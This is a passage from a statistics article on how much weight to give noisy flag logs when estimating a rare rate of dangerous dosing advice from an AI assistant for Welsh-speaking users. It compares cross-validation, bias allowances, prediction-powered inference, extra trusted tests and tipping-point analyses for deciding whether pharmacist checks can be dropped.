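A developer with no calibration cases still has to choose η for the Welsh-speaking users. The data are again 2 harms in 400 trusted runs and 900 flags in 100,000 log records. Suppose pharmacists currently check every dose the assistant gives these users, and the developer will drop the checks only if there is less than a 5% chance that the harm rate exceeds 1%. Based on the trusted runs alone, that chance is 15%.

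### Letting the trusted runs choose η

Lin and colleagues' rule picks the η that best predicts trusted runs the model hasn't seen. For a single harm rate, anyone can do the leave-one-out calculation by hand. At η = 0.01, the log adds 9 harms and 991 harmless runs. If we leave out one of the two trusted harms, the model has 10.5 harms in 1,400 runs, counting the Jeffreys prior's half-harm, and gives the missing harm a probability of 0.75%. If we leave out a harmless run, the model has 11.5 harms in 1,400 and gives that run a 99.18% chance of being harmless. The total score is

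2 × ln(0.0075) + 398 × ln(0.9918) = −9.79 − 3.28 = −13.07.

| η | Probability given to a left-out harm | Probability given to a left-out harmless run | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375% | 99.375% | −13.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.750% | 99.179% | −13.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.880% | 99.111% | −13.022 |
| 1 | 0.898% | 99.101% | −13.020 |

The score is highest at η = 1, so the rule gives the log full weight. The developer would report a harm rate of 0.90%, plus or minus 0.06 percentage points, and drop the checks. But the log's rate may be nearly double the true rate.

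The log scores best because its forecast hardly changes when we leave out a run, not because 0.9% fits the trusted runs well. A constant forecast of 0.5% would score −12.59, better than any row in the table. The trusted runs alone score badly because the model then has to predict each harm from only one other.

With so few harms, the choice of η is also erratic. If the pharmacists had found no harms, the rule would have set η = 0. With one harm, it would have set η to about 0.0018, which borrows 180 runs. With two, it sets η = 1 and borrows all 100,000, as it does for any count up to five. The pharmacists will get a count from two to five 72% of the time if the log is right and the true rate is 0.9%, and 58% of the time if the true rate is 0.5%. Full pooling is therefore only weak evidence that the log is right.

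More trusted runs would help, but slowly. If the true rate is 0.5%, each run favours it over 0.9% by an average of

0.005 × ln(0.005/0.009) + 0.995 × ln(0.995/0.991) ≈ 0.0011 nats.

Four hundred runs provide about 0.43 nats, or odds of roughly 1.5 to 1. Reaching three nats, or odds of about 20 to 1, takes roughly 2,800 runs.

This weakness of cross-validation is well known. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, found that it compares models unreliably when their predictions are similar, when there are few data, or when the models fit badly because of outliers. The Welsh example has at least the first two problems. Vehtari (2020), in *Cross-validation FAQ*, advises treating a difference of less than 4 in the total score as small. The scores in the table differ by at most 0.65, with a standard error of about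 1.2.

The problem also affects common outcomes. *Survey Statistics* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, considers a group of voters that is 40% Democratic. It calculates that cross-validation would need about 13,000 of them to tell the best of three estimates, 41%, from the worst, 44%. (The post mistakenly swaps the scores for 44% and the third estimate, 38%.) That number is too high because the calculation ignores that both estimates are scored on the same voters. Accounting for this reduces it to about 1,500, which is still more than most surveys have in one such group.

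The scores at η = 0.1 and η = 1 differ by less than 0.003. When two scores are this close, the choice between the models usually has little effect on predictions, but it can greatly change the width of an interval. Here, the 95% interval for the harm rate is three times as wide at η = 0.1 as at η = 1.

### Starting from an allowance for bias

The alternative is to decide how wrong the log might be and calculate η from that. Suppose the developer knows that the flagging process raises false alarms, and judges that it could double a true rate of 0.5%. The divergence of a log at 1% from a target at 0.5% is

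D = 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.005) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.995) ≈ 0.00194 nats.

Reznik's cap of 1/(2D) is then about 257 borrowed runs, which makes η about 0.0026. The log adds 2.3 harms and 254.7 harmless runs, so the posterior is roughly Beta(4.8, 653.2). Its mean is 0.73% and its standard deviation is 0.33 percentage points, down from 0.39 with the trusted runs alone. The squared-error formula gives 199 borrowed runs and nearly the same result.

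The answer doesn't depend much on the exact allowance:

| Log's rate could be too high by a factor of | Borrowed sample size | Posterior mean | Standard deviation (points) | Chance the rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 910 | 0.82% | 0.25 | 21% |
| 2 | 257 | 0.73% | 0.33 | 19% |
| 3 | 77 | 0.67% | 0.37 | 17% |

The developer keeps the checks in every row, so a careful discount leads to the opposite decision from the leave-one-out rule on the same data.

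Borrowing with an allowance of a factor of two lowers the upper end of the 95% interval modestly, from 1.59% to 1.51%. The choice of interval matters more. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a standard formula that behaves better than the textbook error bar in small samples. For 2 harms in 400 runs, the Wilson interval extends to 1.80%. Their simulations don't show which interval is better here, because they drew the true rates evenly from 0% to 100% and so included few rare events.

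The FDA calls fixing η in advance "static" discounting, and observes that "dynamic" methods, which borrow less when two sources disagree, often have smaller errors than static ones. That advantage depends on being able to detect the disagreement in the trusted data, and 2 harms in 400 runs are too few to detect a twofold error.

The FDA also suggests that it can help to choose the borrowing method before seeing the results of the borrowed trials. A developer could likewise write down the allowance for bias before anyone calculates the log's harm rate. Otherwise the developer would be tempted to choose an allowance that gives a convenient answer.

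### Labelling a sample of the log instead

Pharmacists could also read a random sample of the log itself. Prediction-powered inference combines their labels with the flags on the whole log:

estimate = harm rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate in the log − flag rate in the sample).

If the pharmacists find 2 harms in 400 sampled conversations (0.5%) and 5 of the 400 carry a flag (1.25%), flags are more common in the sample than in the log, where the rate is 0.9%. The formula therefore lowers the harm estimate. With λ = 0.44, the estimate is 0.5% + 0.44 × (0.9% − 1.25%), or 0.35%.

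Even badly biased flags don't bias this estimate, because the same bias appears in both flag rates and cancels on average. The method therefore needs no discount factor for labelling errors. However, the log must come from the current model and cover the whole target population, including people who use temporary chats.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows how to calculate in advance how many labels the method saves. If the log is much larger than the labelled sample, the number of labels needed falls by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between the flags and the true labels. For a flagging process that catches 80% of harms and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 200, R² is 0.35 at a harm rate of 0.5%. The 400 labels would then give the same precision as about 620 labels without the log, and the standard error would fall from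 0.35 to 0.28 points. This gain is close to what the discounted log adds to the existing evaluation, but it doesn't depend on a guess about bias.

The savings can be much smaller. In chatbot comparisons, *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences 68% of the time, but with a correlation of only 0.18. That corresponds to an R² of about 0.03, which would save about 3% of the labels.

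The original version of the method sets the weight λ to 1, which would raise the standard error in the Welsh example to 0.39 points, worse than ignoring the flags. The best value is about 0.44, but a sample with two harms is far too small to estimate it. *No Free Lunch* (2025) analyses the simpler case of normally distributed data. It shows that estimating λ from the same labels helps only above a minimum sample size when the predictions carry some information, and always makes the estimate worse when they carry none. A developer should therefore set λ beforehand, using the flagging process's known error rates. Even then, the estimated harm rate can be negative when harms are rare. A sample with no harms and five flags would give −0.15%.

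The developer could get more from 400 labels by choosing which conversations to label. Flagged conversations are rare but contain most of the harms, so a random sample has too few of them. If the pharmacists read 50 flagged and 350 unflagged conversations, and the developer weights each group by its share of the log, the standard error falls to about 0.18 percentage points. A simple random sample would need around 1,500 labels to match that. But about 70% of the time, the 350 unflagged conversations would contain no harms, and the estimate would be near 0.4%. The developer would still have to allow for harms that the flagging missed, so the 95% interval would extend to roughly 1.1%.

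### Running more trusted tests

The discounted log is worth at most 257 trusted runs. If a pharmacist needs five minutes to check a conversation, checking that many new runs would take about 21 hours. The developer should compare those 21 hours with the time it would take to debate the choice of η.

About 600 more runs could change the decision. If they contained three harms, the total would be 5 harms in 1,000 runs, and the chance of a rate above 1% would fall to about 4%. The developer could then drop the checks without using the log. If the true rate is 0.5%, the new runs have about a 65% chance of containing three harms or fewer.

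Some newer methods get more information from each test question. Angell and colleagues deliberately make a copy of a model less safe, so that harmful answers are common enough to study, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. This matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a chance of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. However, it measures how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular question, so it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about which questions Welsh speakers will ask. If most of the harm comes from a few questions that the model nearly always gets wrong, the developer needs to test more questions rather than collect more answers to each one.

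It also matters whether a method aims to estimate a rate or to find examples. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* treats these as separate stages. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) focuses on finding examples, and uses the results of a few runs per prompt to choose which prompts to run more. This is sensible for finding dangerous doses before release. But the extra runs concentrate on suspicious prompts, so adding their failures to the original 2 in 400 would make the estimated harm rate too high.

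### Where the decision changes

Readers should be able to see what values of η other than the developer's preferred one would imply, so the next table applies the 5% limit across the whole range.

| η | Borrowed sample size | Posterior mean | 95% interval | Chance the rate exceeds 1% | Pharmacist checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.62% | 0.10% to 1.59% | 15% | Keep |
| 0.0026 | 257 | 0.73% | 0.23% to 1.51% | 19% | Keep |
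| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.82% | 0.42% to 1.36% | 21% | Keep |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.89% | 0.72% to 1.08% | 12% | Keep |
| 0.25 | 25,000 | 0.90% | 0.78% to 1.02% | 4% | Drop |
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.90% | 0.84% to 0.96% | Under 0.1% | Drop |

A little borrowing raises the probability that the rate is above 1%, because it pulls the estimate up towards the log's 0.9%. With more borrowing, the interval narrows around 0.9% and that probability falls, dropping below 5% at about 22,500 borrowed runs (η = 0.225).

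Medical statisticians call this a tipping point. According to *NP-LEAP* (2026), tipping-point analyses have become common when companies borrow outside data in submissions to regulators. Its example varies the share of historical patients treated as comparable with the new ones, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The difference in 12-month survival is statistically significant only at 0.9 and 1, so treating a fifth of the historical patients as not comparable is enough to lose significance.

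A tipping point is more useful if the developer restates it as a claim about the log. By the squared-error formula, borrowing 22,500 runs would be right only if the log's rate were within about 0.06 points of the true rate. A developer who wants to drop the checks because of the log has to defend that claim, and nothing in the example supports it.

Another approach is to change the outside data instead of their weight. *A Practical Framework for Sensitivity Analysis in Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) adds a constant to every borrowed result and finds the smallest shift that changes a conclusion. For the Welsh users, with the log counted in full, the decision would reverse if the log's rate were 0.95% instead of 0.90%, a difference of only 50 flags in 100,000 conversations. If missed harms outnumber false flags by that many, the developer should keep the checks.

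Tables for different methods may not be comparable, since each method has its own parameter that controls borrowing. *Standardized Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) therefore compares two methods by the weight the outside data have after the analysis. Their tipping points on that scale are almost identical, at 0.476 and 0.480, although the starting weights that produce them mean different things. For a harm rate, borrowed sample size can serve as the common scale.

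Labelling the table only by η would also become misleading as the log grows. With ten million records and the same flag rate, an η of 0.0026 would count as 26,000 runs, and the developer would drop the checks without learning anything about the log's bias. Dimitriou, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Data Fusion*, avoid this by varying the assumed correlation between what the trial measures and what the observational data measure. A correlation of 0 uses the trial alone, and 1 pools everything. For any value below 1, some uncertainty remains however large the observational data set becomes. In their example, which uses synthetic data modelled on the semaglutide trial, the trial's conclusion holds at every correlation. A developer with a similar result would not need to decide how far to trust the log.

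### When underestimating is worse

For a safety decision, underestimating a harm rate is usually worse than overestimating it. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested methods for estimating how often small language models produce a given word when the true chance is between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They scored the estimates with a loss that can penalise underestimates more heavily. Their method often did best when the loss penalised errors in both directions about equally. When the loss penalised underestimates much more, a rival method that tended to overestimate did better.

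The developer should still report the mean of its posterior distribution, without inflating it, because Parulekar and Liu's loss is "proper", which means that honest best estimates minimise its expected value. It should consider how bad each of the two errors would be when it chooses what to do.

Setting the limit at 5% amounts to judging that wrongly dropping the checks is 19 times as bad as wrongly keeping them. If it were only four times as bad, the limit would be 20%, and the developer would drop the checks at every η in the table except 0.01. The limit deserves at least as much debate as the discount factor, and the people who would bear the harm have more to contribute on the limit than on the discount factor.

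The direction of the log's bias also matters. Here the log's rate is higher than the trusted rate, so light borrowing makes the developer more cautious. If the log had shown a rate of 0.2%, because users seldom report dangerous doses and the classifier misses many of them, borrowing the same 257 runs would reduce the estimated chance of a rate above 1% from 15% to 4%, and the developer would drop the checks. When a log shows a low rate but may be missing harms, it is safer to require the trusted runs to meet the limit on their own.

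### A procedure for a rare group

1. Define the harm, the users and the decision rule before calculating the log's harm rate.
2. Estimate the rate from the trusted runs alone, with a Beta-binomial or Wilson interval.
3. Correct the log for errors that can be measured, and run trusted tests on the kinds of conversation it leaves out.
4. Write down how wrong the corrected log could still be, with evidence from calibration cases if there are any.
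5. Convert that allowance into a borrowed sample size with 1/E = 1/N₀ + b²/σ², and set η to E/N₀.
6. Repeat the decision for borrowed sizes from zero to the full log, and work out how accurate the log would have to be at the tipping point.
7. If the decision depends on accuracy that nobody can defend, pay for more trusted labels, and keep the safeguards until they arrive.
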